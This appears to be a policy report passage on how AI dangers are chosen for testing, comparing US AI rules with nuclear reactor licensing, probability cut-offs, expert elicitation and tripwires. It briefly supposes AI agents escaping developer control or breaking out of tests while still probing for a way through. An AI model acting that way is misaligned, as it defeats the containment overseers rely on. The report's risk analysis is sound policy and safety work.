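On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups ranging from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer organisation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure to be public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it to write its own rules.

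The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the documents. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models were covered, who had access to the framework, or whether a company in the programme may share its models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could affect the UK institute's testing.

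The NSA has a reasonable case for keeping its test problems secret, because if it published them, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn which skills the agency considers most dangerous. Those risks don't justify hiding whether the tests cover biology or how a company can challenge a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. This would address much of the coalition's complaint without much harm to security.

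Critics also disagree about whether the programme is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a test. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and would give the developer reasons, deadlines and judicial oversight.

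### How narrow should the definition be?

Developers have a good argument for narrow definitions: a law that threatens penalties should let a company work out in advance what it must do. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court could judge such a statement about help with biological weapons far more easily than one about harm to "society", because it would know which evidence was relevant. A closed list of causes also gives a developer an answer when a critic proposes another catastrophic scenario. Despite these limits, the industry group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Late changes to the bill may have altered some groups' positions.

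The drawback is that legislators have to guess how future disasters will happen. The common objection that such laws exclude risks without precedent is only partly true of California's. A risk can be "foreseeable" without a precedent, and the law covers loss of control although no model had caused a mass-casualty event by evading its developer. The list of causes is the stricter limit. It excludes the accident at the chemical plant, for instance, which is easy to foresee and resembles past industrial accidents. The objection applies better to the federal instruction to study demonstrable risks, which would exclude a danger that nobody has learned to test for, however serious it was.

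Neither California's SB 53 nor the proposed federal FRONTIER Act has a good way to correct a wrong guess about what to cover. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new official could raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them, and could not add to the bill's list of causes.

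A narrow duty to assess risks is easier to defend if the duty to report incidents is broad. Reporting takes less work than assessment, and it requires developers to describe what has happened rather than imagine what might. The FRONTIER Act's rule on loss of control would work this way, because regulators would hear about an escape even if it hurt nobody and could ask Congress to change the list before a worse one occurred. Under California's rule, regulators would often learn of an escape only after someone had been injured.

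## Reactor licensing: numerical cut-offs for rare accidents

Guidance for some new nuclear reactors lets designers ignore a catastrophe if its probability is below 5 in 10 million per plant per year. Regulators took decades to reach this figure, and the conditions they attached to it matter as much as the number. None of the American AI laws gives developers such a cut-off.

### The worst credible accident

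Edward Teller, the physicist who first chaired the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's safety committee, recalled asking reactor planners in the late 1940s to "imagine the worst possible accident" and design equipment to prevent it. The committee rejected their analysis if it could think of a worse plausible accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor regulation in 1975, and its guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) also quotes Clifford Beck, a member of the older agency's staff. Beck wrote in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible" to define a credible accident objectively, though he thought the search for one made plants safer.

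Regulators came to call the result the maximum credible accident. A designer had to protect the public against it and could ignore anything worse. This rule already set a cut-off for remote scenarios, but the cut-off depended on what experts meant by "credible".

Early attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the NRC's historian, describes a 1957 study that estimated such an accident could kill 3,400 people. A poll of experts put its probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. When the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, updated the study in the mid-1960s, one contractor used the few available operating records and could conclude only that a major accident would happen at most once every 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, ranged from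 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The highest of these probabilities from the update was 20 trillion times the lowest. Staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

The staff later adopted an informal goal of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for any single scenario, but nobody could check whether a reactor met it. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million reactor-years without an accident, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The same arithmetic applies to clean test runs of an AI model.

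### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident. His team used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a failure, such as a cooling system that delivers no water, and works backwards to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and lost power that could cause it. The analyst then calculates the probability of that failure from records of how often each part fails.

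Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the system fails about once in 900 attempts. An analyst who forgot the shared supply would underestimate the probability of failure by a factor of about 11.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated that a person living in the general vicinity of a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. It gave an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction for accident probabilities.

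Critics attacked the study's data, its calculations and its comparisons with other dangers. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty. In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Wellock (2011), in *The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that the discredited study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant routes to a meltdown, and both occurred there. Regulators had concentrated on a much more dramatic accident, the sudden break of a large pipe, although General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. Looking for the worst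 accident had drawn attention away from a likelier one. The study's calculations were useful for ranking accidents even though few people trusted its absolute figures.

The study's estimate for a core melt, about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, can now be compared with experience. By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of core-melt accidents at that rate was 0.7. There had been two severe ones, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Fukushima followed in March. This rough check suggests that the estimate was somewhat optimistic but not absurd, though many of these reactors, especially Chernobyl's, differed from the American ones in the study. The figure of 1 in 5 billion is too small to check against any operating record in this way.

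### Frequency bands and the floor

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, published *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (NEI 18-04) in 2019. It offers an optional method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The designer calculates the frequency of each sequence of failures, groups similar sequences into families and adds up the frequencies within each family. The total determines the family's frequency band.

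| Band | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the rare end of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrences | 1 in 100 or more | 1 rem |
| Design basis events | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 25 rem |
| Beyond design basis events | 5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 750 rem |

The dose is what a person at the plant's boundary would receive in the 30 days after a release. People receive roughly 0.3 rem a year from natural background radiation, and 750 rem in a month would probably be fatal. The targets help focus attention on the accidents that matter most, but they are not pass-fail limits.

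A rule based only on expected loss would let the dose rise in proportion as accidents became rarer. NEI's targets are stricter. A dose of 1 rem at a frequency of 1 in 100 a year gives an expected dose of 0.01 rem a year. At the floor, 750 rem gives less than 0.0004 rem a year, about 27 times lower. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a similar curve in 1967 because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. The method therefore gives catastrophes extra weight until they become rarer than the floor, after which it gives them much less weight.

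A sudden change in how accidents are treated at the frequency floor would be dangerous without further checks. One check is that the floor applies to the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency, a pessimistic value, so uncertainty makes an accident harder to dismiss. A sequence with a best estimate of 1 in 10 million stays above the floor if its 95th percentile is 1 in a million. If the uncertainty range crosses the boundary between two bands, the designer evaluates the sequence in both.

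Designers also keep sequences below the frequency floor in their calculations to look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. For example, a plant may be safe in a six-metre flood but lose all its cooling in a flood 20 centimetres higher. If the six-metre flood is just likely enough to be above the floor and the higher flood is not, a designer who considered only sequences above the floor would miss the loss of cooling.

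Limits on total risk stop designers from getting a danger below the cut-off by splitting it into many rarer accidents. A hundred variants of an accident, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million, have a combined frequency of 1 in 100,000. Grouping the variants into a family partly prevents this. All events together also may not expose the average person within a mile of the plant boundary to a yearly risk of early death above 5 in 10 million, or the average person within ten miles to a yearly risk of fatal cancer above 2 in a million.

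Parts of the method don't depend on the rare-event calculation. For each design basis event, the designer must show that the plant keeps doses within the legal limit even if only the equipment classified as safety-related works. The designer must also provide several layers of defence, in case the analysis of one is wrong.

NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) endorsed a slightly later revision of NEI's method and warned applicants not to treat the floor as a "hard-and-fast cutoff". In March, the NRC (2026) announced another licensing route, Part 53, which classifies accident sequences as anticipated, unlikely or very unlikely. Part 53 is also optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

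Frequency bands only help with accidents that someone has thought of. The NRC's 2026 guide therefore tells applicants to begin their search for possible accidents with "a blank sheet of paper" and a team of at least three people who cover a wide range of disciplines. According to the guide, people with a ready-made list tend to ask which entries apply to their reactor and forget to ask what is missing.

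### What Fukushima showed

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the site, which the operator, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

The tsunami was outside the plant's design basis because of a decision people had made, which is little evidence of how likely it was. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked for more study. Japanese safety guidelines had also told designers that they need not consider a long loss of power, because someone could be expected to restore it. Both decisions left a severe scenario out of the design requirements without strong evidence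 that it was rare.

The accident also showed how one cause can disable many backups. The chance that 12 generators break down independently in the same hour is negligible, but the chance that they all flood is roughly the chance of a large enough flood. Adding generators in the same low-lying buildings would have improved the calculated reliability much more than the actual reliability.

American regulators responded partly by requiring plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment for an extended loss of power and normal cooling, whatever the cause. NRC's *MBDBE Regulatory Analysis* (2018) lists these measures as "diverse and flexible coping strategies". A plant can prepare this way without first estimating the frequency of every flood, earthquake and fire that might require the equipment.

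### Worst cases in environmental reviews

American law also requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The Atomic Energy Commission at first left the worst reactor accidents out of these studies because it judged their probability to be 1 in 100 million. According to Wellock, the new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the commission to support this estimate with more than judgement. The NRC ended the exclusion in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident.

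In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued a rule for federal agencies. If an agency lacked important information about a project's harms and could not get it at reasonable cost, it had to prepare a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983, a federal appeals court required such an analysis for a port project in Galveston Bay, covering the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo of oil.

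The problem with a worst-case rule is that someone can nearly always describe a worse case. In 1986 the council replaced the rule. Agencies still had to consider improbable catastrophic effects, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture", and was within the "rule of reason". They also had to state what information was missing and summarise the existing evidence. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council, and held that the underlying statute does not require a worst-case analysis.

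The 1986 rule screened scenarios by the quality of the evidence for them, with no minimum probability. A dam failure with a well-understood mechanism therefore remained in the analysis even if it was extremely unlikely. This avoids having to defend a cut-off like 5 in 10 million. But for a new technology there may be little evidence about any serious harm, even one that is quite likely, and Beck's complaint about the word "credible" also applies.

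The council withdrew the rule in April 2025, along with all its other environmental-review regulations, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The statute, as Congress amended it in 2023, still requires them to consider "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Both the reactor floor and the older informal goals assume that someone can calculate a very small probability correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that this assumption often matters more than the calculation. The probability an expert reports is the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. The argument could be unsound because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone made an arithmetical mistake.

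If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The first term is almost exactly 1 in a billion. The second is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Lowering the calculated figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total.

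Competent people make errors of this sort. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Reactor makers made a similar error when they estimated how often a reactor would fail to shut down on command during a fairly ordinary fault. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while independent experts put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany had already failed because of a shared defect.

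Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. If the calculation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1 in a billion if it was, the total risk would be about 1 in a trillion, which is 10<sup>28</sup> times larger. That is still very small, but it would come almost entirely from the possibility that the calculation was flawed.

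The argument's weak point is that it depends on the risk of disaster if the safety calculation is wrong, which nobody can calculate. A critic who chooses a large value can make any activity look dangerous, even though a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely. The best answer is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the same 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster if both are wrong, error adds only 1 in 10 billion to the total risk.

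The argument limits what a regulator can establish with a single calculation. In the first example, the corrected figure of 1 in 10 million is still below NEI's floor. But if the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, the corrected figure would be 1 in a million, twice the floor, however small the calculated probability was. Layers of defence and checks just below the cut-off partly compensate for this, because they protect people even when the analyst makes a mistake.

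### Attempts to give AI risks numbers

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt limits on risk, as reactor designers have. In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that developers decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set capability thresholds, but still base most decisions on capability, because risk estimates are not reliable enough. Murray and colleagues are more willing to base decisions on the estimates themselves.

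Existing company thresholds contain few numbers. Jackson and colleagues quote one of the more quantitative ones, from the AI company Magic. A model would cross it if, among other things, it cut the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold for a malicious expert. Another part of the threshold is whether a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic does not give a number for that probability.

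SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to estimate the missing probabilities by asking experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The researchers asked experts to judge an attacker's chances from the hardest task the model could solve, as Murray and colleagues did later. In structured exercises like this, experts usually answer in private, compare reasons and then answer again, so that one confident person is less able to sway the group. The pilot showed that experts can produce such estimates, but it did not show whether the estimates are accurate.

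The larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine attack scenarios. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the yearly harm without AI. Experts then estimated how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given score on the Cybench or BountyBench benchmark. The researchers put the answers into a Bayesian network and sampled from it many times to get a range of possible losses. They found that AI increased expected harm through higher success rates, faster attacks and access to more valuable targets, in a mix that varied between scenarios. They described the uncertainty as significant.

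A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those leading to it. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI writes 30% of phishing emails. Of those, 40% are convincing, compared with 20% of the rest, and people fall for 5% of convincing emails and 1% of the others. About 2.0% of all the emails then succeed. If AI's share doubles to 60%, the rate rises only to about 2.3%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. At the original 30% share, if an investigator finds a convincing email, the chance that AI wrote it rises from 30% to 46%.

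This lets two analysts who disagree about the total see whether they differ on the emails or the victims, and new evidence on either changes the result. But multiplying the estimates doesn't make them more accurate. If an analyst multiplies four independent factors, each of which could plausibly be three times too high or too low, the product could be about nine times too high or too low, an 81-fold range, even though some of the errors cancel. The *Reactor Safety Study* gave a 25-fold range for its accident probabilities, and reviewers thought that was too narrow.

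The proportionate increase in harm from AI is more reliable than the total, because many errors in the estimate of harm without AI affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel. An evaluator can use this ratio to decide which kind of attack to test next, but a legal limit like those for reactors would require the total.

SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts to produce far more estimates than people had time for. But models trained on much the same text may agree for that reason, so an analyst who treated their estimates as independent would report too narrow a range. Another weakness is that once a model solves every benchmark task, its score can't reflect any further increase in danger.

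Figures could also come from insurers. The American government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to require the same for severe AI risks. This could considerably improve estimates of damage, since insurers know what they have insured and where. It would improve estimates of probability less if the government specified the disaster in advance.

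*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny", so the usual worry about remote scenarios dominating every decision doesn't arise. It adds that regulators must often rely on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the claimed probabilities are even roughly right, no reactor-style cut-off would exclude these disasters, and the effort to measure tiny probabilities could be misplaced for AI. But experts disagree widely about these probabilities, and an overall probability of catastrophe doesn't determine which scenario an evaluator should test. If it were divided among hundreds of specific scenarios, the probability of each would again be small.

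### What reactors have that AI lacks

Reactor analysts have records of small failures. *Initiating Event Rates* (2017) analyses unplanned shutdowns at American nuclear plants from 1988 to 2016, using reports that operators had to file. Meltdowns are too rare to count, so analysts use fault trees to estimate their probability from the rates of more common failures, such as lost power and stuck valves. AI developers have only recently begun to collect similar records by searching transcripts for misconduct, and each company decides what to look for.

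Reactors also change slowly. A plant may run for 60 years, and a pump's failure rate last year is a good guide to its failure rate this year. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and customers can change what it can do by connecting it to new tools. In 2026, one OpenAI model failed every attempt on AISI's hardest network, and the next model succeeded in every completed run. The earlier model's failure rate would have been a misleading forecast of the later model's performance.

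The most important difference for misuse is that an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, looks for the operator's weakest point and changes methods when a defence works. Past frequencies may therefore stop applying once people act on them. Attackers can also repeat a method that succeeds, so many attacks succeed or fail together. Nuclear regulators face the same problem with sabotage and have not solved it with probabilities. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It instead specifies the size, weapons and skills of an attacking group that plants must be able to defend against.

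This suggests using different methods for different AI risks. Frequency bands might eventually suit accidental failures of a stable system that runs millions of times under similar conditions. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the nuclear precedent is to specify an attacker, which requires no estimate of how often such people will try. An agent that breaks out of a test falls between the two, because no person intends the attack, but the agent keeps looking for another way through, as a saboteur would.

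## How the cases justify their choice of tests

Reactor designers may set a scenario aside because it is improbable, but people who choose tests for AI models mostly screen dangers by other criteria, such as whether a danger has a known cause or whether anyone can measure it. They also differ widely in how they treat the risks they cannot measure.

| Case | Who chooses | Screening rule | Role of probability | What evaluators measure | Risks that nobody can measure well |
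|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI | Five criteria, all required | None in the criteria | Capability, against two thresholds | Research Categories, with no thresholds |
| Biology tests | Developers and outside researchers | A threat model for a declared risk | Small; severity and contagion matter more | Knowledge, plans, laboratory success | Anthropic adds safeguards if it cannot rule out the danger |
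| Cyber tests | AISI and developers | No formal rule; staging and scoring are easy | Success rates within the test | Single skills and whole intrusions | Left to expert judgement |
| Invented situations | Researchers | A motive and an opportunity that they can stage | Failure rates within the test | Propensity | The rate in real use stays unknown |
| European code | Drafters name four risks; developers add others | Named, or specific to advanced models, significant and able to spread | Developers must estimate it, with no set limit | Capability, propensity and the model's setting | Named risks stay on the list |
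| American rules | Legislators and federal officials | California: foreseeable and material, from a listed cause. Federal testing: demonstrable | Unclear in California; the FRONTIER Act would weigh it | Developers' own tests; hacking in the federal programme | Can count in California, but not as "demonstrable" |
| Reactor licensing | Designers, with the regulator's approval | A frequency floor | Decides how designers treat each accident | Part failures, calculated frequencies and doses | A specified attacker, and layers of defence |

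The same lack of good evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions. If OpenAI has no good test for a danger, it sets no threshold and can release the model. Anthropic adds protections when its biology tests are inconclusive, and a company that signs the European code must keep assessing manipulation even if the tests are poor.

The reasons for these choices differ too. OpenAI justified its choice by the pace of its releases, which leaves little time for slow studies. Anthropic gave biology priority because a pathogen spreads. American legislators preferred a closed list because they had to write duties that a court could enforce. All three reasons are sound, but only Anthropic's concerns how much harm a danger could do.

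### The errors each rule invites

OpenAI, the European code and reactor designers all look for a causal path from the technology to the harm. This excludes disasters that somebody has named without explaining how they would happen. But people tend to find a detailed scenario more convincing than a vague one, even though each added step makes the scenario less likely. Looking for a causal path also excludes dangers whose mechanism nobody understands, however probable they are.

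With a severity floor, evaluators don't have to test for minor harms, but they may overlook early warnings such as the Hugging Face break-in. If the floor applies to a single incident, as California's does, they may also overlook harms that add up over many incidents.

Choosing tests by measurability has the strongest practical justification, but probably also the most serious drawback. Evaluators who require a good test will focus on risks that already have one, and over time they may come to believe that hacking is more dangerous than manipulation, when the main difference is that hacking is easier to score.

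Under a novelty rule, evaluators count only what AI adds to existing tools, so their results depend heavily on the baseline. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example baseline, Anthropic uses 2023, and California excludes information that is currently public. If the baseline moves forward every year, evaluators can miss gradual gains.

Courts are familiar with foreseeability as a test, but almost anything looks foreseeable after a disaster. The test also gives developers some reason not to investigate a danger, because they would have to assess it once they could foresee it. A frequency floor can lead to false precision, because analysts can calculate a probability far smaller than the chance that their calculation is wrong.

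These errors add up when a rule requires several criteria at once. Suppose each of five criteria wrongly excludes 10% of the dangers that deserve attention, and the errors are independent. Together the criteria would exclude 41%. Under the European code, a risk can get onto the list by either of two routes. If each route wrongly excluded 41% of those dangers, again independently, only 17% would fail both. However, developers would have to assess more risks that turn out not to matter.

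### When a test is worth running

A more direct way to choose between tests is to estimate how much harm each would prevent:

value of a test = expected loss × chance that the result changes a decision × share of the harm then averted

The first section compared a rare catastrophe with an expected loss of 100 deaths a year and a commoner disaster with an expected loss of 10. Suppose that a developer who changes its decision averts all the harm. The only test for the rare catastrophe is a loose proxy, with a 5% chance of changing what the developer does. The test for the commoner disaster is much better, and has an 80% chance. The values are then

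- rare catastrophe: 100 × 0.05 × 1 = 5 deaths averted a year;
- commoner disaster: 10 × 0.80 × 1 = 8 deaths averted a year.

The evaluator should test for the more common disaster, even though its expected harm is only a tenth of the other's, because a test prevents harm only if someone would act on the result. This is a better reason to choose measurable capabilities than convenience.

This ranking is easily reversed, however. If the rare catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is 1,000 deaths and the value of testing for it rises from 5 to 50. The two tests are equally valuable at a probability of 1.6 in 10,000, which evaluators could not distinguish from 1 in 10,000 using any available record. The last factor can also reverse the ranking. If criminals could soon download a similar model from someone else, the developer's decision might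 avert only a fifth of the more common harm, and the value of that test would fall from 8 to 1.6.

The formula also undervalues a good test because it assumes the result is as likely to change the decision when the model is harmless as when it is dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability needed for the rare catastrophe, and all the expected loss comes from that possibility. A perfect test would change the decision in exactly those cases and avert all 100 expected deaths. A perfect test for the more common disaster could avert at most 10. Evaluators who have only a poor proxy for the rare catastrophe may therefore be justified in leaving it untested this year, but a better proxy would be very valuable.

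At $10 million per life, averting five deaths a year is worth $50 million annually, far more than the $1.9 million the laboratory trial cost. Both tests would be worth running if an evaluator could staff them, although a full calculation would subtract the benefits lost when a false alarm delays a useful model. The ranking matters mainly when both tests need the same few specialists.

Timing is another consideration. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model how long evaluators take to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. They place all dangers on one scale of severity and use a sensitivity, r, to describe how well tests cover each part of the scale. If r is constant and a model has passed the threshold by d, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is 1 − e<sup>−rd</sup>. If r is 1, that chance is 39% when the model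 is half a unit past the threshold and 95% when it is three units past.

If evaluators have no tests just above the threshold, r is zero there, and they notice nothing until the model reaches the next level they test. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests for more severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do. A single scale fits successive levels of hacking skill fairly well. It helps less in choosing between hacking and biology, because evaluators would first have to agree on which danger is further along the scale.

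### Whether probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to assigning any probability to the rare catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and already give little attention to some conceivable risks, such as alien invasion.

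Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of extinction by AI can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer would do, because no set of past events resembles it closely enough. It also can't be calculated the way an astronomer calculates the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, because AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number drawn from intuition is not such a reason.

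A defender of forecasting can reply that the decision depends on a probability even if nobody states it. In the example above, an evaluator who chooses the more common disaster is in effect assuming that the other has a yearly probability below 1.6 in 10,000. Stating the figure at least lets a colleague dispute it. This reply is good when somebody has to divide a budget, but much weaker when a government wants to ban or fine something, because the people affected can reasonably object to a penalty that depends on a guess.

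Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that someone can verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, scores on automatically graded tests will increasingly overstate what models can do on other tasks. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence, and it has the advantage that a government can strengthen hospitals or software without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

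*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand strong evidence before they act. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof depends on the industry it might regulate. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence, for example by requiring incident reports and independent risk assessments.

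This is a serious objection to the federal focus on "demonstrable" risks, but it leaves open how strong the evidence should be before a government stops a release. On that question, the two positions are closer than they first appear, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject unreliable numbers as grounds for restrictions, and a duty to report incidents doesn't need such a number.

### Tripwires and declared assumptions

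A developer can avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe by deciding in advance which abilities would require it to act. Karnofsky, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), called these abilities "tripwires" and suggested that a good one is, roughly, an ability that a plausible threat model connects to very large harm, that would require demanding safeguards, and that models might acquire fairly soon.

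The last criterion fits the test-value calculation well. A test's result cannot change a decision if every model is certain to fail for the next ten years, or if every model already passes. But evaluators applying the criteria must still judge plausibility, and "fairly soon" is itself a forecast. A tripwire also depends on the developer's willingness to act when a model reaches it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic's new policy moved away from "hard commitments", though Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

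Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more sceptical of tests. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer would have to explain why it believes its list of threats is complete enough, its proxy tasks resemble the real ones, and its tests draw out the model's full ability. If it could not justify these assumptions, or if the tests showed unacceptable danger, it would have to halt development.

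Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gives an example of how such an assumption can fail. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software memory flaws of a common type. After other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A developer that had taken the first score as an upper bound would have badly underestimated the model.

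Predicting what a future model will be able to do takes further assumptions. Developers often look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous ability may follow too quickly for the next scheduled test, or that both may appear together because one improvement caused both. Such surprises are less serious when the risk is misuse, since a developer can still test the finished model before releasing it. If the model itself is the danger, that test could come too late, because the model could already cause harm during training or internal use.

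The penalty is the proposal's weak point. Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would stop most frontier development. People who think that goes too far can still accept the first half of the proposal, because writing assumptions down lets others see which part of an argument has failed.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) shows how a developer could specify the attacker assumed in a test. Before the test, evaluators would record the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Readers of the laboratory trial of novices could then see immediately that the assumed attacker was a beginner with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory,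 and that the result would not be reassuring about a trained biologist with a year.

Zhang also quotes Krueger, who worked on *Pitfalls* with Casper. In February 2026, Krueger warned Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". For misuse, this claim is a little too strong, because a model that fails easy tasks even after testers try hard to help it probably isn't much use to an attacker. But such failures have become rarer. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

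### Anthropic's AI research threshold

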